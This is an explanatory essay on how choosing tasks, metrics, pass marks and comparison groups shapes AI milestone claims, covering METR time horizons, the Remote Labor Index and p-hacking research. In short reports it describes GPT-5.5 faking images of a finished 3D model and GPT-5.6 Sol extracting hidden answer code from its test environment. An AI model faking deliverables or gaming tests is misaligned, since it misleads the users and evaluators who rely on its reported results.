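# Task selection as a hidden degree of freedom in AI capability milestone claims

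## Milestone claims and the choices behind them

A milestone claim is a public statement that an AI system has done some kind of task or reached some level for the first time. Examples are "Computer beats world chess champion", "AI passes the bar exam" and "AI writes a book". Companies make such claims when they launch products, researchers make them in papers, and newspapers repeat them. The claims are appealing because everyone has some idea of what it takes to write a book, whereas few people have any feel for a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems).

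The wording of a milestone claim usually fits many different tasks. For example, "AI solves open problem in physics" would be true if a system solved any of the huge number of open problems in physics, so each of them is a qualifying task. Some are famous, while others are open mainly because nobody has spent a month on them. Whoever makes the claim decides which qualifying tasks the system attempts and which success to announce, and readers seldom learn what the alternatives were. Task selection means choosing which task, category, metric or comparison group will count towards the claim. It can mislead without anyone lying, because a reader who correctly believes that the system solved its problem may still badly misjudge how it would do on the next one.

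### One task, some tasks or most tasks

"AI can now do X" can be read to mean that a system can do at least one task of kind X, that it succeeds at such tasks at a certain rate, or that it can do most of them. The first is an existence claim. The other two are rate claims, and the third sets a threshold of one half.

A single success shows only that a model can do a task at least once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens by reporting that, before release, the models had designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. These results are remarkable, but they are existence claims, and the sentence that lists them gives no denominator, meaning the total number of tasks or attempts, including failures. Solving two black-hole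 problems out of two would suggest much more reliable models than solving two out of two hundred.

The same results can give different scores depending on how success is counted. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, with 63 runs in all, or three per task. The model passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once (95%) and succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs (92%). It must have passed 18 or 19 tasks every time (86% or 90%), because the one task it never passed accounts for three of the five failures and the other two fall on one or two further tasks. The gaps are small because the model is very good at these tasks. A system that succeeds a third of the time on every task would, in three independent tries, pass about 70% of tasks at least once and about 4% every time.

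The Remote Labor Index is designed to support a rate claim. It contains 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, and human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's version. Its headline number, as The Decoder explains, is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%, or six projects, so the existence claim "AI can complete a paid freelance project to a professional standard" was already true. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, which is still less than half of the projects but more than sixteen times the rate of about a year earlier. Existence claims are criticized for exaggerating progress, but here one would have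 missed all of it.

Claims about "most" tasks are the hardest to check. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether the new model is artificial general intelligence, which he defines for this purpose as being "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. He answers "almost". Checking that answer would require a list of the tasks and a list of the experts, and there is no agreement on what either list should include.

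### Six things the wording leaves open

A degree of freedom is any choice that can change a test's result and is left to whoever runs or reports the test. A typical milestone claim involves at least six: the task, the category, the metric and its pass mark, the human comparison group, the number of attempts and the budget, and the timing of the announcement.

One choice behind a milestone claim is the task. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* points out that the public to-do lists of open-source software projects include everything from a typo in an error message to work that would take experts several years. The claim "AI resolves issue in major software project" would be true whether the AI fixed the typo or completed the years of work.

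The category matters because a model can lead in one and trail in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from the research group Epoch AI, by category. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Either company could therefore have announced that it had the world's best model in a category people care about.

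A milestone claim also depends on the choice of metric and pass mark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models work that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked it as they would mark a colleague's. The two leading models met 65% of the items on the marking scheme, but Hong and her colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. They also suspect that the items the models met tended to be the easier ones. The 65% could be reported as "AI does two-thirds of researchers' work", while the same outputs score zero if the pass mark is "good enough to use". Later models did not change this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index.

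How evaluators score refusals can also change a model's rank. Claude Fable 5 declined some test questions under its safety policies, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer them in its place. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top where evaluators accepted the substitute answers, but dropped significantly where they scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. It is not obvious which scoring is right, because people who want to know what the model is capable of will prefer a different method from people who have to rely on its answers.

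Whether an AI is "better than humans" depends on which humans it is compared with. For editing a marketing video, the comparison could be with a randomly chosen adult, who has probably never opened the software, or with the freelancer a client would pay. The Remote Labor Index uses the freelancer, which is the harder standard and the one relevant to jobs.

Attempts and budget are easy to overlook because headlines rarely mention them. In the mid-2026 round of the Remote Labor Index, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 a project and the other models $50. Fable 5 had the larger cap because its price per unit of text was higher, so the extra money did not necessarily buy three times the work. The agents also had a new harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It included a second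 AI agent that played a demanding client and sent work back for correction until it was satisfied or the money ran out. Any improvement on the earlier 2.5% therefore reflects both the models and the harness. US export controls also cut the Fable 5 run short at 218 of the 240 projects. The evaluators worked out the worst case, which announcements of single successes often leave out. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have fallen from the 16.1% given in the news report to 14.6%, still well ahead of the rest.

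The last choice is timing. A company can test each new version of a model on the same task and say nothing until one succeeds, and the announcement will look the same as if the first try had worked. Timing can also make a model's first scores too low. Epoch AI found that outside firms that host open models often serve the newest ones with bugs that they fix later, while independent evaluators want to publish as early as possible.

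### Researcher degrees of freedom

The idea that such choices matter predates the current AI boom. Psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many choices a scientist can make in collecting and analysing data, some of which the scientist may prefer because they give a positive result. Exploiting that freedom until something looks statistically significant is called p-hacking.

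Machine learning has plenty of the same freedom. Epoch AI examined it stage by stage, using as an example GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Four popular programs for running the test each gave the model different instructions, and their default settings for randomness ranged from none to fairly high. These choices apparently matter little for GPQA-Diamond. Epoch's scores for one open model ranged from 74% to 80% across the variants, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

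The picture changes for agents, meaning systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, a change of harness alone moved GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on another agent test, depending only on the type of connection that the tester used to reach its model. And OpenAI once reported results on 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems, because it had trouble setting up the rest. (That omission can move a score by 4.6 points at the very most.)

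All of these are choices about how to run a fixed list of questions. Outsiders can get the list and run it again under other settings, which is how Epoch found the differences. A milestone claim often has no such list, because the full set of tasks from which the announced success was drawn, its reference class, may exist only in the memory of the people who chose the task. Rerunning the successful task won't recover that set. Task selection is therefore harder to detect than a favourable prompt, and it may affect the result much more.

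### Proxy tasks and degenerate successes

Two older problems with milestones come from the tasks themselves. Second Thoughts, writing in 2023, when GPT-4 was the model to beat, describes both.

A proxy task stands in for something harder to measure. People wanted to know whether computers could reason, and chess looked like a good proxy because it seems to require reasoning and anyone can see who won. But a program that mechanically searches possible moves, using rules of thumb to judge positions, can play excellent chess and do nothing else. The bar exam is a proxy for practising law. GPT-4 passed it while still lacking long-term memory and regularly making up facts, either of which would have got a lawyer into trouble. According to the essay, a good proxy is small and self-contained, with everything the candidate needs on the board or in the exam booklet. These features make it easy to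 score but also allow solutions that do not carry over to messier work.

The essay offers self-driving cars as the contrasting case, a real-world task on which progress kept falling short of forecasts. This is suggestive, but the essay uses only a handful of examples picked with hindsight, so its own task selection is open to question. The Epoch staff tests are better evidence. In those tests, Hong and colleagues also found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment.

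Tests that use real work instead of proxies can understate progress, because once AI can handle some kind of job, people hand that job over and it leaves the pool. The share of *open* software issues that AI can fix might stay near zero however good AI becomes, because the fixable ones would no longer be open. Epoch's researchers have already removed a basic chart-making exercise from their test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep a test informative, but it means that the 65% average leaves out something the model does well, and a reader who compares such averages over the years will see less progress than there was.

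A degenerate success meets the wording of a milestone but misses its point. The standard example is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book of poems, prose and dialogue by a program named Racter. The publisher advertised the book as "the first book ever written by a computer". In one passage, a jackal watches a crow "happily and sloppily". Racter ran on a home computer and strung words together at random, following rules of English grammar and some information about which words go together. It occasionally inserted a ready-made sentence.

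Henrickson (2021), in *Constructing the Other Half of The Policeman's Beard*, reconstructed how the book came about. William Chamberlain, one of the two creators of the program Racter, told readers in the introduction that apart from a spelling check the text was "completely unedited". That may well be accurate, but Chamberlain chose which pieces of output to print and in what order, and an artist, Joan Hall, made collages that gave the fragments a semblance of sense. It is unclear how much of Racter's output went unprinted, because the introduction does not mention the selection and the code that produced the book appears to be lost. Henrickson also quotes the columnist A. K. Dewdney, whose students had once programmed a computer to imitate the poet e. e. cummings. It produced "about a bushel of poetry", nearly all of it terrible, and Dewdney could remember one good line. He observed that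 with enough output, chance will eventually produce something fairly impressive.

The choice of category also helped the claim that Racter was first. Other programs had written prose before it. A team at the University of Wisconsin had one composing murder mysteries by 1973, and a Yale doctoral student built another storyteller a few years later. Racter's book could plausibly be called the first computer-written prose book for a mass readership, and finding a publisher was the decisive step in achieving that.

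### How this differs from contamination and fraud

Contamination and fraud can also make a milestone claim misleading, and they are worse than task selection in that they cast doubt on the success itself. In contamination, the training data included the test questions, so a right answer may show only that the model memorized it. In fraud, the success never happened, and AI systems can now commit the fraud themselves. 新智元 reports that in one 3D-modelling project on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of the finished object, and only someone who opened the 3D file and inspected its geometry could tell.

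Different checks catch these faults. Asking for a result again under supervision should expose fraud. A contaminated model will pass the same question again but do worse on a new one of equal difficulty. A success that came from task selection can pass both checks, since the system really can do that task and perhaps others very like it. The weakness appears only when someone tests the system on tasks drawn at random from the whole reference class. Even then, a correct solution to a problem about black holes is still correct, however many other problems the model got wrong.

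## How choosing the easiest task changes what a success shows

Suppose a company gives its AI system 100 open problems and then announces that AI has solved an open problem. The success is real, but its strength as evidence of the system's ability depends on how likely the system was to solve at least one of the 100, and even a weak system can have a high chance of doing so.

### The chance of at least one success

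If a system solves each problem independently with probability p, it fails on all n problems with probability (1 − p)^n and solves at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A system that solves 1% of such problems has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of solving at least one out of 100. For a system that solves 10%, the chance is 99.997%.

Statisticians measure how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another by dividing its probability under the first by its probability under the second. "It solved one" is 99.997% likely from the stronger system and 63% likely from the weaker one, so it favours the stronger by only 1.6 to 1. If the company had instead named a single problem in advance, a success would have been 10% likely from the stronger system and 1% likely from the weaker one, favouring the stronger by 10 to 1. A reader who initially thought the two systems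 equally likely should be 61% confident that the system is the stronger one after the announcement, and 91% confident after a success on the problem named in advance.

Reporting how many problems were attempted can reverse the conclusion. The weaker system has a 37% chance of solving *exactly* one problem in 100, while the stronger one has a chance of about 0.03%, because it would normally solve around ten. "AI solves one open problem out of 100" is therefore evidence for the weaker system, by about 1,250 to 1, although it describes the same event as "AI solves open problem".

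A company can also make up for a weak system by trying more problems. A system that solves one problem in a thousand has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand tries, the same chance that a system that solves one in a hundred has in a hundred tries. Outsiders seldom know how many problems a company tried, though mathematics is a partial exception.

In practice, results on different problems are somewhat correlated. A system may solve every problem that yields to a certain technique if it has mastered that technique, and will solve none of them if it hasn't. For a given average success rate, this clustering makes at least one success less likely, so the formula somewhat overstates the chance of an announcement.

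### How early the first success comes

So far all the problems have been equally hard. When difficulty varies, trying many tasks also makes the first success come earlier, and a simple model shows by how much.

In a simple model, task difficulty and system capability share one scale, and a system can do a task once its capability reaches the task's difficulty. Difficulties follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A system can do a task of average difficulty when its capability reaches the mean, but its first success comes when its capability reaches the difficulty of the easiest candidate task. With 10 candidates, the easiest is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. With 100 candidates, it is 2.51 below.

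To turn this into time, we can assume that the standard deviation is 0.5 units and that capability grows by 0.55 units a year, a rate from published benchmark scores. The easiest of 10 tasks is then 0.77 units easier than average, which equals 1.4 years of growth (0.77 / 0.55). The easiest of 100 is 1.25 units easier, or 2.3 years.

| Number of candidate tasks | How far the easiest lies below the mean | Lead of the first success over the average task | Share of all such tasks within reach at that point |
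|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations | 1.4 years | 6% |
| 100 | 2.51 standard deviations | 2.3 years | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 standard deviations | 2.9 years | 0.06% |

A company can pick the easiest task without knowing in advance which one it is. If it tries all 100 and announces the first success, it has picked the easiest one, even if everyone involved thought it was a typical problem.

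The last column of the table shows how low the success rate can be when an existence claim first becomes true. In this model, when the system first solves one of 100 candidate tasks, it can do about 0.6% of tasks of that kind. The rate then rises quickly, to 8% after one year, 38% after two and 79% after three. Dismissing the first success as a fluke of selection would therefore badly underestimate the system three years later, even though it would be accurate at the time.

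These figures depend on the assumptions. Doubling the spread in difficulty would double the leads, and doubling the growth rate would halve them. The dates in the table are also averages. With 10 candidates, the actual first success would typically come within about half a year of the date given. Real difficulties may not follow a bell curve either. If a field has many easy problems that nobody has bothered with, the first success will come even earlier.

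Choosing the easiest task makes AI look further along than it is. Whether it also makes progress look faster depends on whether the number of candidate tasks changes. With 10 candidates, a reader who assumes that each announced success was on a typical task will overestimate capability by 0.77 units. If there are still 10 candidates next year, the overestimate will be the same, so the reader will date each level of capability too early but see capability grow by the correct 0.55 units.

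If the number of candidates grows from 10 to 100 in two years, however, the overestimate grows from 0.77 units to 1.25. That adds about 0.24 units a year to the apparent pace, making it 0.79 instead of 0.55, or 44% too fast. Such growth seems plausible, since cheaper models make it easier to try many tasks. But the effect is hard to sustain. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only another 0.37 units, so keeping the pace inflated by the same amount would take more than ten times as many candidates every two years.

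### Selecting for luck

Picking the easiest task differs from picking the luckiest result, although people often call both cherry-picking. Suppose ten equally good versions of a system each take a 100-question test, with a 50% chance of getting any question right. Luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points (the square root of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5). On average, the best of the ten will score about 7.7 points (1.54 × 5) above the true level. The company reports 57.7%, but the winning version's expected score on a fresh test is still 50%.

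The 1.54 appears again because this is also the extreme of ten draws from a bell curve. Using 10,000 questions instead of 100 shrinks the gain from luck from 7.7 points to about 0.8. But more questions or repeats don't reduce the gain from choosing the easiest task, because they don't change how difficult the task is.

Two extreme cases show the difference between a lucky success and a repeatable one. One system has a 1% chance of success on every attempt at any problem. The other reliably solves one problem in every hundred and never solves the rest. Over 100 problems drawn at random from a large class, both have a 63% chance of at least one success to announce. If each then retries a problem it solved, the lucky system will fail 99 times out of 100, while the reliable one will succeed. A repeat run can therefore tell the systems apart, but its result doesn't help predict whether either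 will solve the next problem, since both have a 1% chance.

### One set of runs, several scores

Even when the tasks are fixed, those reporting a test can choose an easier standard for passing. They can count any success in several tries, as with the Ruby on Rails tasks. If each try independently had a 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in six tries would be 98%.

Real AI systems often get the same result each time they try a task. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, runs each of its software tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where extra tries help. Its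 success rate on a single try is therefore around half, but the reported rate would be about two-thirds if one success in six tries were enough, and about one-third if all six had to succeed.

The best measure depends on whether anyone can easily recognise a success. If a proof checker or a set of software tests can pick the one good answer out of six, the user benefits from all six tries, and "at least once" is a fair measure. Without such a check, the user doesn't know which of the six answers to trust, so the single-try score is more relevant.

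All-or-nothing scoring can similarly make steady improvement look like almost no progress followed by a breakthrough. Suppose a system has an independent probability r of getting each step of a ten-step task right. Its average score is r with partial credit and r^10 with all-or-nothing scoring. When r rises from 50% to 80%, the all-or-nothing score rises from 0.1% to 11%. When r rises another 15 points, to 95%, that score rises to 60%.

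In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were "emergent", meaning that smaller language models lacked them and larger ones had them, often with a sharp jump in between. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric had produced many of the jumps. When they scored the same outputs with partial credit, the sharp rises mostly became smooth. That was a good reason to stop treating the jumps as mysterious. Partial credit is better for predicting a success, but all-or-nothing scoring is often better for judging whether a system is useful yet, because a sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong.

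### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks also has a pass mark. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on 170 software and machine learning tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours, and ran AI systems on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. It does not measure how long the AI itself works, which is usually much less.

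To find the horizon, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve that amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For it to be 80%, (t/h)^β must equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, so that success falls off more gradually, it is only a tenth.

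The same system can therefore support very different headlines. OpenAI's o3 could have been described with either "AI does half a day's expert work" or "AI reliably does half an hour's work." It completed several tasks that take people more than four hours, but its 50% horizon was about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so o3's 80% horizon would have been about 20 to 30 minutes.

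Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures for newer models, taken from METR's data file in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
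| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The ranking of models can also change with the pass mark. At 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but at 80% Gemini is ahead. Neither lead is secure, because the margins of error are very wide. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 at 50% runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes this to a shortage of very long tasks, many of which have guessed human times, and to the best models now solving most of METR's tasks. METR regards any reading above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks, and only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long.

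METR published new evidence in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is still four to ten times shorter, as usual, these models would complete tasks of four to ten hours with 80% success. Even four hours exceeds the longest 80% horizon in the table, 3.1 hours.

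Someone who wants to leave an AI unsupervised might well care most about its 99% horizon. With a β of 1, that would be 99 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

How evaluators score cheating can matter even more than the pass mark. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model often exploited flaws in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. There is a decent argument for its usual rule, since a user who wanted the work done would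 not be happy with an answer obtained by cheating, but a company looking for a record could have chosen a higher figure.

### Why the trend is sturdier than the level

A stricter pass mark, much like a constant number of candidate tasks, moves the dates and mostly leaves the slope unchanged. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, and 80% horizons every 204. At the more recent doubling time of about 129 days that Metavert gives, an 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon reaches the same length about ten months later.

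Kwa and colleagues point out that tasks taking people equally long can vary widely in how hard they are for AI. A batch that happens to be easy similarly raises the horizon of every model at once, so they are more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another.

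The choice of human comparison group can change the level even more than that. When Kwa and colleagues examined fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An AI that matches a contractor on a job lasting a full workday may therefore be doing work that a maintainer would finish in under two hours. METR's horizons are based mainly on people with little background knowledge of the project, so they are longer than they would be if based on experienced staff.

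Some choices do affect the slope, however. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software faults, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models of the same period. They suggest that the people who estimated how long the SWE-bench Verified tasks take may have underestimated the easy ones more than the hard ones. That would make the same improvement span more doublings and so shorten the doubling time. Underestimating every task by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged.

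The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. A chart that covers the first jump will make progress look faster than it was, and the horizons of current models are well past that range.

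### The sceptic's pick

Task selection also helps someone who wants to show that AI can't do something. The hardest of 100 tasks lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so under the earlier assumptions AI solves it 2.3 years after the average task. About four and a half years therefore separate the first and last of the 100 tasks to be solved, and during that time a true example can support either "AI can do X" or "AI still can't do X". Even a system that gets 99% of tasks right has a 63% chance of failing at least one in a hundred, so a sceptic who keeps looking will usually find a failure. GPT-5 always solved some tasks of about two hours and always failed others, so an enthusiast or a sceptic could have chosen one to demonstrate live with little risk of the opposite result.

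Some benchmarks have this bias by design. Kwa and colleagues note that HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, kept only questions that the best models available at the time got wrong. The first scores on such a test will be low almost regardless of how good the models are, and comparing them with people's scores is unfair because the questions were not also filtered for people's mistakes.

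Sceptics can choose the metric as well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal research, all at 80% success. Naam estimates the chart's horizons for the same models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizon for the best models in September 2026 is 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure works out at about 12 minutes.

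Naam has a reasonable case for using real work. Automatic scoring favours tidy tasks with a clear right answer, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. But tasks that nobody could have completed make a high pass mark much harder to reach. If 10% of the internal tasks are impossible, a system has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, no system can reach 80%. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections readers have raised.

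Naam also argues that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's figures from June to October. Kwa and colleagues had found that the trend was similar on messy and tidy tasks for models up to early 2025. Naam's evidence is newer and closer to real work, but five months at one company is a short period for judging a trend.

Strict standards can also make people slow to recognize progress. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. By early March, the best estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". The 80% horizons have also risen fast, from 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about three hours for the early Mythos Preview in April 2026.

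### When to report the best case

For some questions, the best case is the right one to look at. Someone hiring an AI accountant wants to know how it does on ordinary accounts, but someone assessing whether a model could help an attacker break into a power station needs to know whether it can do so at all, since one success may be enough. If attempts are easy to repeat and failures go unnoticed, the relevant risk is the chance that at least one attempt works, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n for n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries.

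Best-case testing is also the strongest way to show that an ability is absent. In the model with 100 candidate tasks, a system that fails the easiest task is on average still more than 2.3 years away from being able to do the typical one. A failure on the task an enthusiast would pick is therefore reassuring, even though a success on it is weak evidence of broader ability.

A model's failure on a test for dangerous capabilities is only informative if the testers really tried to make it succeed. METR's guidelines for such tests tell evaluators to use whichever version of the model performs best, give it good tools, and correct "spurious" failures, those that a small fix would remove, such as a truncated prompt or a refusal on ethical grounds. The evaluator may even count a run with such a failure as a success. This would be unacceptable in a product comparison, but it makes sense in a test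 for danger, because a thief who steals the model can train the refusals away, and millions of users will together try more tricks than any evaluator has time for. It also makes it harder for a developer to have a model judged safe by tuning it to fail the test. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it wrote them.

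Testing a model on hard tasks may not reveal the upper limit of its abilities if it solves some of them. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find that limit. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR could not find the limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 could probably not "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to base that judgment partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. This danger depends on reliability over weeks of work, which a single success on a hard task would not establish, so the relevant evidence is again a success rate.

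A best-case result still needs to be labeled as one when it is quoted outside the safety report. "The model completed the attack in one of 50 attempts, with refusals removed and the best available tools" is a useful warning to a security team. If it is shortened to "AI can now carry out cyberattacks", it becomes an ordinary milestone claim, without the information readers need to judge how often the attack would work.

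## Selective reporting in medicine and psychology

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on what they show. Medicine and psychology have studied it for much longer than AI research has. In medicine, researchers can also often consult a written plan that shows what people intended to measure before they saw the results, which AI announcements usually lack.

Most of this work concerns statistical significance. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. A significant result with no real effect behind it is a false positive, and a single planned test of a useless treatment should produce one 5% of the time.

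### What a few open choices can do

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated 15,000 experiments in which all the data came from the same distribution, so any difference between groups was due to chance. They also simulated a researcher making up to four common choices after seeing the data.

| Choice left open | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
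|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| Report either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

No single choice does much damage, but a researcher can combine them. Three outcome measures, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four ways of comparing the conditions make 72 possible analyses. If these were independent, at least one would come out significant by chance 98% of the time. The actual figure is 61% because the analyses reuse the same data, so their results tend to agree.

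A planned test detects a real effect at most 100% of the time, so a significant result is at most 20 times as likely if the effect is real as if there is no effect (100% against 5%). With all four choices open, it is at most 1.65 times as likely (100% against 60.7%). This is about as weak as the evidence when an AI company tries 100 problems and announces that it solved one. In that example, the announcement was only 1.6 times as likely with the stronger of the two systems as with the weaker.

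Simmons and colleagues also produced a false result with real people. In their first account, 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and those who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.04). This account was true, but it left out a third song, by the children's band the Wiggles, which brought the number of students to 34. The researchers had checked the results after about every ten students, without planning when to stop. They had also asked a dozen questions, on subjects as varied as the square root of 100 and Canadian quarterbacks. The result depended on adjusting for the age of the students' fathers, and without that adjustment p was 0.33.

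In the simulations, the choices must cause the differences between the rows of the table, since nothing else varies. The simulations don't measure how many researchers make all four choices. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data, but that is only one of the four.

As a remedy, they proposed that authors decide in advance when to stop collecting data, collect at least 20 observations per condition, and list every measure and condition. They conceded that these rules would not expose whole experiments that researchers ran but never wrote up. People can also cite such rules without understanding them. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) begin a retrospective on their paper by quoting a 2012 article that cited it to defend a *small* sample, arguing that an unnecessarily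 large one might have led to a false positive.

### Honest researchers and forking paths

The term "p-hacking" suggests trying one analysis after another until something works. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that the same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one analysis, if different data would have led to a different analysis.

Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a maths test when the questions are about health care, and Republicans when they are about the military. The theory could account for the pattern appearing only among men, who are supposedly more ideological, or only among women, who are supposedly more sensitive to context. The researcher looks at the data, runs the one comparison that seems sensible and reports it honestly. But the 5% error rate holds only if the researcher would have run the same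 test whatever the data looked like.

In the first experiment of Daryl Bem's 2011 paper on extrasensory perception, students seemed able to foresee where erotic pictures would appear on a screen, but not other pictures. Bem replied to critics that the hypothesis about erotic pictures came first, and Gelman and Loken see no reason to doubt him. They object that success with the other pictures, only among men, or only in the second half of the session would also have been taken as evidence of extrasensory perception.

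This is an argument with examples, and it gives no estimate of how common the problem is. The problem is also hard to prove in any particular case, because it depends on what people would have done with data they never saw.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data to measure how much honest choices in analysis can affect a result. The teams used data on 2,053 footballers and their encounters with 3,147 referees to test whether players with dark skin are more likely to get red cards. Twenty teams found a significant positive relationship and nine did not. The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for those with the lightest. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither their expertise, their initial beliefs, nor their colleagues'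 ratings of their methods explained much of the variation.

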